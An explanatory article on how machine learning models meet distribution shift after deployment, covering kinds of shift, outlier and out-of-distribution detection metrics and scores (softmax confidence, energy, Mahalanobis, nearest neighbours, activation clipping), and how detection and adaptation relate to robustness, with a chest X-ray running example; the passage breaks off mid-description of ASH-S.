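# Outlier detection and autonomous adaptation after deployment as parts of AI model robustness

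## How data change after a model is deployed

Developers train a machine learning model on a fixed set of examples, and people then use it on newer data. Most training methods assume that the new data come from the same source as the old, but often they do not. Hospitals replace their scanners, customers change their habits, and new diseases and products appear. A distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. A shift can lower a classifier's accuracy without any outward sign, because the classifier still gives an answer, often a confident one, for every input.

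Developers can prepare a model for some shifts before they release it. This preparation aims at pre-deployment robustness, the ability of a fixed model to keep its performance under a stated range of input changes. Detection and adaptation also matter once the model is in use. Detection means recognising inputs outside what the model learned, and adaptation means changing the model while it is in use.

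A hospital might train a neural network on its own chest X-rays to sort patients into three classes (healthy, pneumonia and heart failure), and a second hospital might then use it. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar test of pneumonia detectors, using 158,323 films from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a hospital network in Indiana. The researchers measured the probability that a network gives a higher pneumonia score to a random film with pneumonia than to a random film without it, where 50% is chance. A network trained at Mount Sinai reached 80.2% on new films from Mount Sinai and 71.7% on films from the NIH. One trained at the NIH reached 75.0% on NIH films and 69.5% on films from Mount Sinai. Neither network did significantly worse in Indiana,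 but Indiana supplied only 39 films with pneumonia, so that comparison could easily have missed a real loss.

These hospitals differed in several ways at once. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai films and 1.2% of the NIH films, and Mount Sinai's patients were on average 16 years older than NIH's. The labeling methods also differed. Human curators labeled the Indiana films, while the other institutions each used a different program to extract diagnoses from radiologists' reports. Identifying what went wrong in such a case requires a way to separate these changes.

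### Four kinds of shift

Write x for an input, here a film, and y for its correct label, here the diagnosis. The training distribution p(x, y) states how often each combination of film and diagnosis occurs at the first hospital. It factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y)

Here p(x) is how often each kind of film appears, and p(y | x) is the probability of a diagnosis given the film. Similarly, p(y) is the share of patients with each diagnosis, and p(x | y) is how often each kind of film appears among patients with a given diagnosis. The kinds of shift differ in which of these terms change at the second hospital.

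Under covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y | x) does not. The second hospital has a new scanner, so its films differ in contrast and grain, but each film still deserves the same diagnosis. Networks can fail on these films because they learn cues specific to a hospital as well as signs of disease. Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the hospital a film came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of films from Mount Sinai and the NIH. When they selected films so that pneumonia was about ten times as common at one of these hospitals as at the other, a pneumonia detector trained on both did better on new films from those two hospitals but not on films from Indiana. In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021) found that COVID-19 classifiers were also accurate on films from familiar sources and poor on others.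 They attributed this to features such as differences between X-ray machines and in how patients were positioned.

In label shift, p(y) changes while p(x | y) stays the same. During an influenza season, for example, more patients have pneumonia, but each case looks the same as before. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes a pneumonia classifier trained in August, when 0.1% of patients had the disease. In January, it predicts pneumonia for 5% of patients. Suppose a certain shadow is 100 times as common on the X-rays of pneumonia patients as on other X-rays. A patient with the shadow then has about a 9% chance of pneumonia when 0.1% of patients have the disease, and an 84% chance when 5% do. A classifier that still assumes the August rate will therefore tend to label doubtful cases healthy, and Lipton and colleagues suspect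 that the true January rate is above 5%.

The measure that Zech and colleagues used compares sick patients with healthy ones, regardless of how many there are of each, so a pure label shift would not change it. The large difference in pneumonia rates therefore cannot by itself explain why the Mount Sinai network did worse at the NIH, and the films or the labels must have differed too.

Semantic shift occurs when new inputs belong to none of the classes the model was trained on. For example, a patient may have a lung disease that nobody had described when the network was trained. The network still divides its confidence among healthy, pneumonia and heart failure, although none of them is correct. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), a survey that much of the field follows, treats "label shift" as another name for semantic shift. Lipton and colleagues,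 however, use "label shift" in a sense that excludes semantic shift, since their method requires every class in the new data to have occurred in training.

Under concept shift, the correct label for the same input changes. For example, a medical society might revise its diagnostic criterion so that films with a faint shadow, which used to count as healthy, now count as pneumonia. The distribution of films, p(x), may stay the same while p(y | x) changes. Label shift also changes p(y | x), as the influenza example shows, but it doesn't change how each class looks, whereas a new criterion moves films from one class to another. Concept shift can also be gradual. In *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) give the example of a delivery drone whose motors slowly wear out until the model that predicts its movements is dangerously wrong.

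The right remedy for a data shift depends on its cause. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) points out that a light recalibration of a model's outputs can often correct for a change in how common a disease is, but can make the model's probabilities much worse if the real cause is a new scanner. Methods that make images from different scanners look alike fail when the disease rate has changed. Telling the two causes apart is hard because both can alter the model's outputs in similar ways. For example, a jump in the rate of predicted pneumonia from 0.1% to 5% could be due to influenza or a new scanner.

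### What each component receives and returns

| Component | Receives | Returns | Acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment robustness | Training data and an assumed range of changes | A fixed model | Before release |
| Detection | One input, or a window of recent inputs | An alarm, or no alarm | During use |
| Adaptation | Incoming inputs, sometimes with labels that arrive late | A changed model | During use |

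The assumed range in the first row is essential to defining robustness. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024), in *Machine Learning Robustness*, call a model robust if input variations within a specified domain do not reduce its performance by more than a permitted tolerance. They argue that robustness is hard to assess unless both the domain and the tolerance are stated. The developers of the X-ray network might vary the brightness and contrast of their films within limits, train on the altered copies, and check that accuracy drops by no more than two percentage points. This check would give the second hospital some evidence of how the network handles a slightly darker scanner, but not of how it handles an unknown disease.

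Detection works on single inputs or on groups, and some shifts are visible only in groups. A single chest X-ray of an unknown disease may look strange enough to raise an alarm, but an X-ray of pneumonia in January looks ordinary, and the influenza season is visible only in the number of such X-rays over a week or a month. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore compared a reference set of 2,000 chest X-rays with windows of 100 to 1,000 new ones. If the diagnostic criterion changes but the X-rays do not, neither approach can detect the change until labels made under the new criterion arrive. An alarm does not change the classifier, and someone still has to decide what happens to the patient.

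Adaptation changes the source model, which is the model as released. Researchers call it test-time adaptation (TTA) when it uses only the unlabelled inputs that the model has to process anyway. Hospitals often do get labels later, for instance when a laboratory result confirms or rules out pneumonia some days after the X-ray.

In autonomous adaptation, a deployed system changes its own parameters, memory or plans without a developer approving each change. In retraining, the developers change the model. *AI Maintenance* (Chen and Das, 2023) describes the conventional cycle, in which the model's parameters are frozen at release and developers collect new data or update the model when monitoring shows a drop in performance. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction based on when the improvement becomes available. If a system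 stores what it sees during use and a separate pipeline later trains on it offline, the survey counts that as training. The X-ray network would be adapting autonomously if it adjusted itself overnight to the brightness of the second hospital's films. A team would be retraining it if they gathered those films, had radiologists label them, trained a second version and tested it before release, which would let them reject a bad update before it reached a patient.

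### Outliers and out-of-distribution inputs

An outlier is an input unlike most of the data. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a distribution other than the one the model was trained on. Many papers use the terms interchangeably, but an input can be either one without being the other.

A chest film from one of the few patients born with the heart on the right side is an outlier, but it is not OOD, because it comes from the same population as the training films. The network may well still get it wrong. Sinha and colleagues point out that a model can predict poorly on rare inputs even without a distribution shift, because a finite training set contains too few of them. The films made in one morning on the second hospital's new scanner all differ from the training films, but none stands out from the others, so a search for outliers within that batch finds nothing. Yang and colleagues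 similarly define outlier detection as taking a complete set of observations and treating the majority as normal, and OOD detection as comparing new inputs with the training distribution.

Whether films from a new scanner should count as out-of-distribution (OOD) is a matter of convention, and studies disagree. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, an updated version of a widely used benchmark, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) proposed a formal definition, which earlier work had lacked. They define a new distribution as OOD if, for any share below 100%, some region of inputs and labels contains more than that share of the new distribution and practically none of the reference distribution. For example, a picture of a car is OOD for a model trained on animals. Read strictly, the definition would also cover films from a new scanner if they never resembled the old ones. However, the benchmark uses class to decide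 which images are OOD, so a blurry photograph of a dog remains in-distribution because the correct label is still "dog".

Medical imaging does not fit this scheme well. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that in high-risk tasks such as medical image classification, a model may have to reject any input that deviates from its training data. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025), a set of medical benchmarks, labels brain scans from a scanner absent in training "in-distribution" but still tests whether detectors can identify them. It does so because medical training data are often scarce, and flagging an unfamiliar scanner may be more achievable than building a model that works on all scanners. It classes brain scans with stroke lesions as OOD for a model trained to distinguish healthy people from Alzheimer's patients. It also classes CT scans of the same patients as OOD, even though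 the diagnoses are unchanged, because those images differ so much from the magnetic resonance scans used in training. Detection rates are therefore hard to interpret without knowing what each study counted as OOD.

### Measuring a detector

Most detectors compute an OOD score for each input, a number that is higher the more unusual the input seems, and raise an alarm when it reaches a threshold. Suppose a detector scores ten films from the second hospital on a scale from 0 to 100:

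- five films from the familiar classes: 10, 20, 30, 40 and 90
- five films of the unknown disease: 35, 60, 70, 92 and 95

The familiar film with a score of 90 could be the patient with the heart on the right.

Zech and colleagues used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, for pneumonia. For an OOD detector, AUROC is the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher score than a random normal one. The ten films form 25 pairs of one OOD and one normal film. The OOD film with a score of 35 outscores three normal films, those with 60 and 70 outscore four each, and those with 92 and 95 outscore all five. The OOD film therefore has the higher score in 21 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 84%.

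AUROC doesn't depend on a single threshold, but a hospital has to choose one. FPR@95 is the false positive rate at the threshold where the true positive rate is 95%, and its meaning depends on which films count as positive. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) counts OOD inputs as positive. The detector must then catch at least 95% of the OOD films, which means all of them when there are only five, so the threshold has to drop to 35. Two of the five normal films, at 40 and 90, are also flagged, so FPR@95 is a false alarm rate of 40%. If normal films are positive instead, the detector must accept all five of them, so the threshold has to rise above 90. Three of the five OOD films, at 35, 60 and 70, then pass as normal, and FPR@95 is the rate of missed OOD films, 60%.

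Both versions of FPR@95 are in common use under the same name. In the first version of the benchmark *OpenOOD*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) count normal inputs as positive, while Zhang and colleagues count OOD inputs as positive in version 1.5. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, found the same split across the literature, and some papers that do not state their choice. Gutbrod and colleagues say that OOD inputs are positive, but define FPR@95 at the point where the detector classifies 95% of the normal data correctly. Taken literally, that would give every detector a false positive rate of 5%, so it is unclear which error they report. AUROC is the same under both conventions, which makes it safer to compare across papers.

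AUROC can still make a detector look better than it is. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested a detector called ODIN on a classifier of small photographs, using a single threshold that raised false alarms on 5% of normal images. ODIN missed 4% of the OOD images from one collection but 51% of those from another, a set of house numbers, even though its AUROC on that set was 90%. Benchmarks often use a separate threshold for each OOD collection, which hides this difference, but a hospital has to set its threshold before it knows what kind of unfamiliar film will arrive.

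## Why detection and adaptation are counted apart from robustness built in before release

A hospital would not need an OOD detector if its network could read every X-ray correctly, however unfamiliar. Researchers disagree about how far robustness could replace detection and adaptation, and about whether all three should share one name.

### Where published schemes draw the line

Ben Braiek and Khomh define robustness by a stated domain of input changes and a tolerance. They list OOD detection as a separate requirement for a safe AI system, alongside robustness and a reliable estimate of how uncertain each prediction is. One robustness score they describe divides a model's accuracy on altered inputs by its accuracy on the originals. If the X-ray network is right on 90% of ordinary films and 72% of darker ones, its score is 0.8. A detector that flagged every misread film would make the network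 much safer to use, but the score would still be 0.8. Ben Braiek and Khomh do link detection to robustness, since it can help developers work out the range of changes within which a model is reliable. They mention "adaptability" in their opening description of robustness, but their final definition covers only how far a model's performance drops.

In *A.I. Robustness*, a survey of about 370 papers, Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues call robustness ill-defined. They group methods for improving it by whether developers apply them to the training data, to the design and training of the model, or to the finished model. Methods for the finished model include removing unstable parts of a network and merging several networks. No group covers monitoring a model in use or changing it in response to new inputs. They assign research on unknown inputs to a neighbouring field, although they think that field's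 methods could directly improve robustness.

Engineers of safety-critical systems have to account for a model's whole working life, which *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) divides into data management, model learning, model verification and model deployment. Robustness tests belong to verification, but a deployed model should also be fit for purpose, tolerated and adaptable. A model is "tolerated" if the wider system can cope with its occasional wrong outputs, which requires detecting them and replacing them, for example with a fixed safe value or the last good output. Monitoring for distribution shift helps the system do this and helps show that the model is still fit for purpose.

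In this scheme, "adaptable" means only that engineers can easily update the model, for instance while a driverless car is parked and empty, or on a backup copy while the live copy keeps running. Some models also learn during use, but Ashmore and colleagues assign this learning to the model learning stage because such updates are so closely tied to the model itself. Their scheme therefore treats autonomous adaptation as part of building a model, and only managed updates as part of deploying it.

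In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) separate robustness (withstanding hazards) from monitoring (identifying hazards). They put anomaly detection under monitoring because detectors can warn human operators. They put adaptation under robustness, on the grounds that training cannot anticipate everything and models will have to "adapt to an evolving world". The two categories overlap somewhat, since their goals for robustness also include detecting unforeseen attacks.

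Sinha and colleagues also group adaptation with robust training, as two ways to improve a model's predictions under a shift. They treat detection separately, as a way to know when to trust a given model. For robots, however, they organise the problems by timescale. A delivery drone has to respond to a single strange input within moments. Over a full delivery, a monitor has to allow for the similarity between successive inputs. Over the life of the fleet, engineers retrain the models offline to make the system more reliable.

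Most of these schemes keep detection apart from robustness, and the main disagreement is over adaptation. That disagreement depends largely on whether robustness is a property of a system or of a model. If a system is robust when it keeps working for years, then adaptation is one way to make it robust. If robustness belongs to a fixed model, then adaptation produces a different model and developers have to measure its robustness again, which also makes a model that keeps changing hard to certify.

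### What worst-case training leaves out

One argument for separation is that robust training protects a model only against the shifts its developers assumed. A common approach, which Sinha and colleagues describe, is to optimise a model's worst-case performance within an "envelope" of shifts. Let U be the set of distributions in this envelope, and let R(f, Q) be the average loss of model f on distribution Q. The loss here is simply the error rate. Ordinary training looks for the model with the lowest error rate on the training distribution. Worst-case training instead looks for the model that achieves

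min over f of [ max over Q in U of R(f, Q) ]

The inner step finds the distribution in U on which a given model does worst. The outer step picks the model whose worst result is the least bad.

Suppose the developers of the X-ray network include three kinds of film in U: ordinary films, films that are 20% darker and films that are 20% brighter. They have two candidate networks with these error rates:

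| Films | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4% | 7% |
| 20% darker | 20% | 9% |
| 20% brighter | 11% | 8% |
| 50% darker (outside U) | 35% | 41% |

Ordinary training favours network A, which makes three fewer errors per hundred ordinary films. Worst-case training favours network B, because its highest error rate within U is 9%, compared with 20% for network A. If the measurements are accurate, the developers of network B can promise an error rate of at most 9% on any mixture of the three kinds of film. Network B does worse than network A on films that are 50% darker, but the objective does not include those films.

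The developers could enlarge U, but they would have to know by how much. Sinha and colleagues note that the right size is often unclear, and that researchers often avoid the question by considering only subpopulations of the training data. Ben Braiek and Khomh also accept that natural shifts are often unanticipated, and suggest using artificial distortions in their place. It is hard to list every variation in advance, even for familiar objects. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a driverless car may see a stop sign on a shirt, on the side of a bus or upside down in a traffic officer's hand.

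Worst-case training can't handle some shifts even if the developers foresee them. Suppose they add to U a ward in which every patient has a lung disease that is not among the network's three possible answers. The worst-case error rate is then 100% for network A, network B and any other network with the same three answers, so the objective no longer favors one network over another. The developers can make progress only by allowing another response, such as an alarm.

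A changed diagnostic criterion causes a different problem. Suppose 10% of films have the faint shadow that counts as healthy under the old criterion and as pneumonia under the new one. A fixed network classifies each of these films the same way under both criteria, so it is wrong under exactly one of them. Its two error rates therefore add up to at least 10%, and the higher one is at least 5%. A network with information about which criterion applied could classify all of these films correctly.

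The argument is therefore strongest for semantic and concept shift, where no fixed model of this kind can succeed, and weaker for covariate shift, where a wide enough U may cover all the inputs the model receives.

### Information that arrives after release

Another argument is that developers often cannot get data about the new conditions until the model is in use. This data can be useful even without labels. Sinha and colleagues note that models often improve drastically when adapted to inputs from the new conditions, even with simple algorithms.

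The most elementary method they mention for covariate shift gives each training example a weight. Let p(x) be how often a kind of film appears in the training data and q(x) how often it appears at the second hospital. The weight is

w(x) = q(x) / p(x)

Because the correct diagnosis for a given film is the same at both hospitals, the weighted average loss on the training films estimates the average loss at the second hospital. Suppose 10% of the training films are dark, compared with 60% at the second hospital, and the network misreads 20% of dark films and 5% of the rest. Its error rate at the first hospital is 6.5%. Dark films get a weight of 6 and the others a weight of about 0.44, which gives an estimated error rate of 14% at the second hospital. The developers could then retrain with the same weights, so that errors on dark films count for more. This requires films from the second hospital,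 but not their diagnoses. The method fails for any kind of film that is missing from the training data, because p(x) is then zero.

Sometimes the release of a model causes the shift. Ashmore and colleagues warn that people may change their behaviour in reaction to a model, and call such changes especially pernicious. For example, doctors who come to trust the X-ray network might start sending it harder films than it was tested on. The developers could not have collected these films before release, because doctors would choose them only once the network was in use.

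Adaptation can also happen before release. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a drone delivery service that is about to enter a new country and has a small budget for trials there. A hospital could similarly collect a few hundred films from its new scanner and adjust the network before using it on patients. The hospital would be adapting the network, in the sense of using data from the new conditions, while still preparing it for release. When developers know where a model will be used, this argument gives them little reason to separate adaptation from robustness built in before release. The argument matters more when nobody knows what will change, as with a new disease, or when the change happens gradually during use, as when a drone's motors wear.

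### Ignoring a change and noticing it

The goals of robustness and detection can also conflict. If a hospital replaces its scanner, a robust network should give the same diagnoses as before, while a detector of distribution shift should detect that the scans have changed. If the detector relies on the network's outputs, it may have little evidence of the change, because the network has been trained to respond the same way to old and new scans. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that this problem is built into the design of image classifiers. Developers choose architectures and training data that keep predictions the same when, for example, an object moves to another part of the picture, and using those predictions to detect such changes works against that design.

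Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, proposed a test for the opposite problem, in which a detector flags changes it should ignore. In this test, a detector must flag images of new classes but accept images of known classes whose appearance has changed. Most earlier tests either left out such altered images or counted them as out-of-distribution.

In one experiment, researchers trained a small network on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, and tested several outlier detectors. One simple detector flags an image if the network has low confidence in its top answer. When the normal test images were 10,000 MNIST digits, this detector had an AUROC of 99.4% on pictures of clothing and 88.8% on letters. The researchers then added 26,032 photographed house numbers and 9,298 digits from another handwriting collection to the normal images, and the AUROC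 fell to 39.7% for clothing and 32.5% for letters. Both values are below the 50% expected by chance, so the detector now tended to rate digits in an unfamiliar style as stranger than clothes or letters.

The same study suggests why detectors had looked so good on the standard test. The researchers built a score from the average and spread of the signals in the network's first layer, which mostly reflect an image's style rather than its content. On that test, the score had an AUROC of at least 99.8% for both clothing and letters. A detector could therefore do almost perfectly by relying mostly on style, without using whether an image shows a digit.

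Yang and colleagues then designed a detector that takes a score based on the network's final features and removes the part that style can explain. It reached 80.2% for clothing and 96.7% for letters on the full-spectrum test, but on the standard test it reached only 95.0% for clothing, less than the simple confidence detector. Ignoring style made the detector more tolerant of unfamiliar digits but also discarded information that had helped to identify clothing.

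A similar test used a network trained to recognise COVID-19 on 4,944 chest X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. The normal test images included 375 chest X-rays from two other sources. The confidence detector had an AUROC of only 11.3% on CT scans and 32.1% on X-rays of bones, so it usually rated these as more normal than the chest X-rays. The study gives no result for the same detector without the images from other sources, so it is unclear how much of the failure was due to them.

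Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison on a much larger scale, with a network trained to recognise 1,000 classes of photographs. For the full-spectrum test, they added newly collected photographs, images in different styles, and blurred or otherwise corrupted images to the normal set. On new classes that are hard to distinguish from the known ones, the confidence detector's AUROC fell from 76.0% to 60.8%. Most detectors lost more than ten percentage points. A method that groups the classes into broader categories lost the least, falling from 72.9% to 66.2%.

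Whether these extra alarms are mistakes depends on what the alarms are for. Zhang and colleagues count them as mistakes because a blurry picture of a dog still shows a dog. But their classifier was right on only 54% of the normal images in the full-spectrum test, compared with 76% in the standard one, so an alarm about an altered image could be useful if the classifier is likely to get that image wrong. A hospital might best respond to a strange film of a known disease by asking a radiologist to read it, while a series of films of an unknown disease might call for an investigation. One score with one threshold cannot distinguish these cases, so separate detectors for changes in style and for new classes might work better.

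Training a network to detect outliers better can also make it less robust. Li and colleagues tested this with outlier exposure, a method that trains a classifier to be unsure about a collection of unrelated images. They trained two networks with the same architecture on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained one in the usual way and the other with outlier exposure, using images from 597 other classes. They tested accuracy on the known classes under covariate shift, using two other photograph collections and a version of CIFAR-10 with 15 types of corruption, such as blur, fog and noise, and averaged the results over three training runs.

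Outlier exposure improved the detection of new classes on most test sets, though not on handwritten digits. It also lowered accuracy under covariate shift by more than 10%. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to training the network to be uncertain about a wide range of inputs. Lower confidence alone doesn't necessarily change a classifier's top answer, so the extra training must also have changed how the network ranks the classes.

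It is less clear how much outlier exposure reduces accuracy on ordinary images. Li and colleagues report a significant loss there too, but Zhang and colleagues, using a nearly identical set-up, found that ordinary accuracy fell only from 95.1% to 94.6%, while the average AUROC on new classes similar to the known ones rose from 88.0% to 94.8%. Developers who saw only Zhang and colleagues' results might conclude that outlier exposure barely reduces accuracy. They would have to test altered images as well to find the loss that Li and colleagues measured.

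The experiment used small photographs, one network architecture and one collection of outliers, so the loss of accuracy may differ in other settings. Many detectors avoid this trade-off because they compute a score from a finished classifier without retraining it. They cannot make its answers less accurate, although their false alarms can still lead people to discard correct answers.

### The case against strict separation

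Some training methods, such as pretraining a network on a broad range of images before training it for a particular task, improve both robustness and detection. Zhang and colleagues tested DINOv2, a network pretrained on a very large collection of unlabeled images, by training a simple classifier on its features. The DINOv2 version classified images more accurately and detected new classes better than a network of the same type trained only on the 1,000-class task, in both the standard and the full-spectrum tests. Sinha and colleagues also note that larger and more diverse training sets are among the most effective ways to make models work under new conditions.

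A possible explanation is that a network trained on only a few classes learns only what it needs to tell them apart, while broad pretraining gives it a richer description of each image. This may help it both to recognise a dog in a blurry photograph and to notice that a fox is not a dog. Li and colleagues compared 54 models and found support for a link between the two abilities. Among models with low to medium accuracy on the known classes, detection of new classes improved almost in proportion to accuracy.

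However, pretraining can also make the test easier. Li and colleagues point out that some of the best models in their comparison had been pretrained on a collection that included the supposedly new classes. These models' high scores do not show that they could recognise a class absent from all their training data, such as a previously unknown disease. Even with the largest model Li and colleagues examined, some errors remained that no detector based on its features could remove.

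Data augmentation, or adding altered copies of the training images, can also help with both goals. Zhang and colleagues tested AugMix, which blends several altered versions of each image. On the full-spectrum test, it raised classification accuracy from 54.4% to 57.5%. For new classes that are hard to distinguish from the known ones, it raised the confidence detector's AUROC from 60.8% to 63.1%, and that of a detector using stored features of the training images from 61.2% to 69.7%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that varied training images make a network rely less on superficial patterns that also occur in images of unknown classes.

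These gains did not appear in every test. For new classes that were easier to distinguish, AugMix left the feature-based detector's AUROC almost unchanged at about 83%, and another augmentation method lowered it to 77%. Still, the results show that robustness and detection do not always conflict. The effect on each depends on the training method, the detector and the kind of unfamiliar image.

A further objection is that a robust system may need neither an alarm nor an update. If the X-ray network reads films from a new scanner as accurately as before, an alarm only wastes staff time. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that frequent false alarms can cause alarm fatigue, in which operators stop paying attention. An update would not help and could make the network worse. Li and colleagues think that for mild covariate shifts, many users would rather have a model that keeps working than one that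 only reports the change. In SAIL-ON, a US research programme on agents that face unexpected changes, reacting well to a change did not depend on detecting it well.

It is hard to know when a system is robust enough to do without these safeguards. A network can be confident and wrong, so its outputs alone cannot show whether it is reliable. If the new scanner's films fall within the range that the developers tested, those tests give the hospital some grounds for trusting the system. Otherwise, radiologists have to check a sample of the new films, and they need a prompt to do so, such as an alarm or the news that the hospital has bought a new scanner.

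## Scoring a single input as in or out of distribution

Most OOD detectors reuse numbers that a classifier already computes. The X-ray network first turns a film into features, a long list of numbers that describe patterns in the film. Its last layer combines the features into logits, one number per class. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities of healthy, pneumonia and heart failure. A detector can compute its score from the features, the logits or the probabilities, often without retraining the network.

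Other detectors need a second model. Li, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications*, list methods that rebuild the input from a compressed version and measure the error, and methods based on generative models. Some generative models estimate how probable each image is. Hendrycks and colleagues found that a leading model of this kind, trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, could assign higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers than to the CIFAR-10 photographs. Zhang and colleagues left generative methods out of their benchmark, partly because nobody had shown that they worked on large collections of photographs.

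### Confidence and energy

Write f_c(x) for the logit of class c. Softmax gives that class the probability

p(c | x) = exp(f_c(x)) / Σ_j exp(f_j(x))

where the sum runs over all the classes. The confidence detector, which did badly on digits in unfamiliar handwriting, relies on the largest of these probabilities, the maximum softmax probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed it as a baseline for others to beat.

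"A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks" warns against reading a network's softmax probability as a real measure of confidence. A network trained on handwritten digits gave random noise an average top probability of 91%, because the exponential function in softmax grows so fast that a small lead in the logits becomes a large lead in probability. But the network usually gave real digits an even higher top probability, so ranking inputs by that probability still separated digits from noise with an AUROC of 90%.

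Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a different score from the same logits, the energy:

E(x) = −log Σ_j exp(f_j(x))

Large logits give a low energy, so a high energy suggests an unfamiliar input. Suppose the X-ray network's logits for healthy, pneumonia and heart failure are (4, 1, 0) for film A and (10, 7, 6) for film B.

| | Film A | Film B |
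|---|---|---|
| Logits | 4, 1, 0 | 10, 7, 6 |
| Sum of exponentials | 58.3 | 23,527 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.936 | 0.936 |
| Energy | −4.07 | −10.07 |

Each logit of film B is 6 higher than the matching logit of film A. This multiplies every exponential by the same factor, about 403, which cancels when softmax divides by the sum. The energy does not involve this division, so it is exactly 6 lower for film B. A confidence detector therefore gives both films the same score, while an energy detector scores film A as more unusual.

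The two scores are related by

log max_c p(c | x) = E(x) + max_c f_c(x)

For film A this is −4.07 + 4 = −0.07, and for film B it is −10.07 + 10 = −0.07. Softmax confidence depends only on how far the top class leads the others, while energy also depends on how large the logits are overall. A film of an unknown disease might produce weak signals for all three diagnoses but a slightly stronger one for healthy, and softmax could turn that small lead into high confidence. In a real example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 network gave a CIFAR-10 test image a top probability of 1.0 and an image of a house number 0.99, but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

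Liu and colleagues argue that training pushes down the energy of familiar images, but the example shows a limit to this argument. The usual training loss is −log p(y | x), where y is the correct class, so it depends only on the softmax probabilities. If both films are healthy, they have the same loss, so training does not directly reward film B's lower energy. Energy works to the extent that familiar images produce larger logits in practice.

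Energy detectors often miss fewer unfamiliar images than confidence detectors. Liu and colleagues tested both on a CIFAR-10 network with six collections of unfamiliar images, using thresholds that accepted 95% of normal images. On average, the confidence detector missed 51% of the unfamiliar images and the energy detector missed 33%. The average AUROC rose much less, from 90.9% to 91.9%, and the energy detector had a lower AUROC on pictures of textures and house numbers, so most of its benefit was at that particular threshold.

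### Distances between features

By the time a network has reduced a film to three logits, it has discarded much of what it computed. Another approach is to compare the film's features with those of the training films. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, assume that the features of each class form a bell-shaped cloud, a Gaussian distribution. Their detector needs the average feature vector μ_c of each class, and a matrix Σ that records how much the features vary, and vary together, within classes. The same Σ serves all the classes. For a new film with features h(x), the score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

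M(x) = min over c of (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ measures each difference relative to the normal variation. Suppose there are only two features, which vary independently with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. One film differs from the nearest class average by 3 in the first feature, and another differs by 2 in the second. The second film is closer in ordinary distance, but it is 4 standard deviations away, while the first is 1.5 away. The detector therefore rates the second film as far more unusual, with a score of 16 compared with 2.25 for the first.

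The method depends on the shape of the clouds of features. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) ran a statistical test on each class's features and found that they did not follow a Gaussian distribution. If the pneumonia films form two separate clusters, for example, the average of all the films may lie in an empty region between the clusters, and a strange film that falls there would look normal.

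Sun and colleagues avoid this assumption by measuring the distance to individual training images. They first divide each feature vector by its length, so that only its direction matters:

z(x) = h(x) / ‖h(x)‖

The detector then scores the new image by its distance to the k-th nearest training image. Suppose the nearest training films lie at distances of 0.05, 0.60 and 0.65. With k = 1 the new film looks familiar because of one odd training film, but with k = 3 its score is 0.65 and it looks unusual. Sun and colleagues used k = 50 for CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images.

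In their tests on CIFAR-10, the nearest-neighbour score averaged an AUROC of 94.6%, compared with 86.5% for the Mahalanobis distance. The Mahalanobis results varied widely, with 97.8% on house numbers but 69.6% on photographs of places. The nearest-neighbour score improved to 97.9% when the researchers trained the network to place images of the same class close together. They also found that distances between ordinary features worked poorly without such preparation, and that dividing the features by their length was important.

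A nearest-neighbour detector has to store features from the training images, and a Mahalanobis detector needs them at least once to compute its averages. Zhang and colleagues warn that the stored features could expose information about the training data, which would matter to a hospital that shares its network with others.

### Clipping and pruning activations

A further group of methods alters the features before the last layer turns them into logits. ReAct, which Sun, Guo and Li proposed in 2021, limits every feature to a maximum value c:

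h_i → min(h_i, c)

Clipping at c = 2 changes the features (0, 1, 1, 3, 5) to (0, 1, 1, 2, 2). Unfamiliar images can trigger a few extreme features, which produce large logits and cause an energy detector to score the image as familiar. Clipping reduces the effect of these features. The developers choose c from the training data so that most normal features stay below it.

ASH, short for activation shaping, removes the small features instead. Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues (2022), in *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, describe several versions. The one called ASH-S works as follows:

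1. Add up all the features of the image to get s₁.
2. Set the smallest features to zero, often as many as 90% of them.
3. Add up the remaining features to get s₂.
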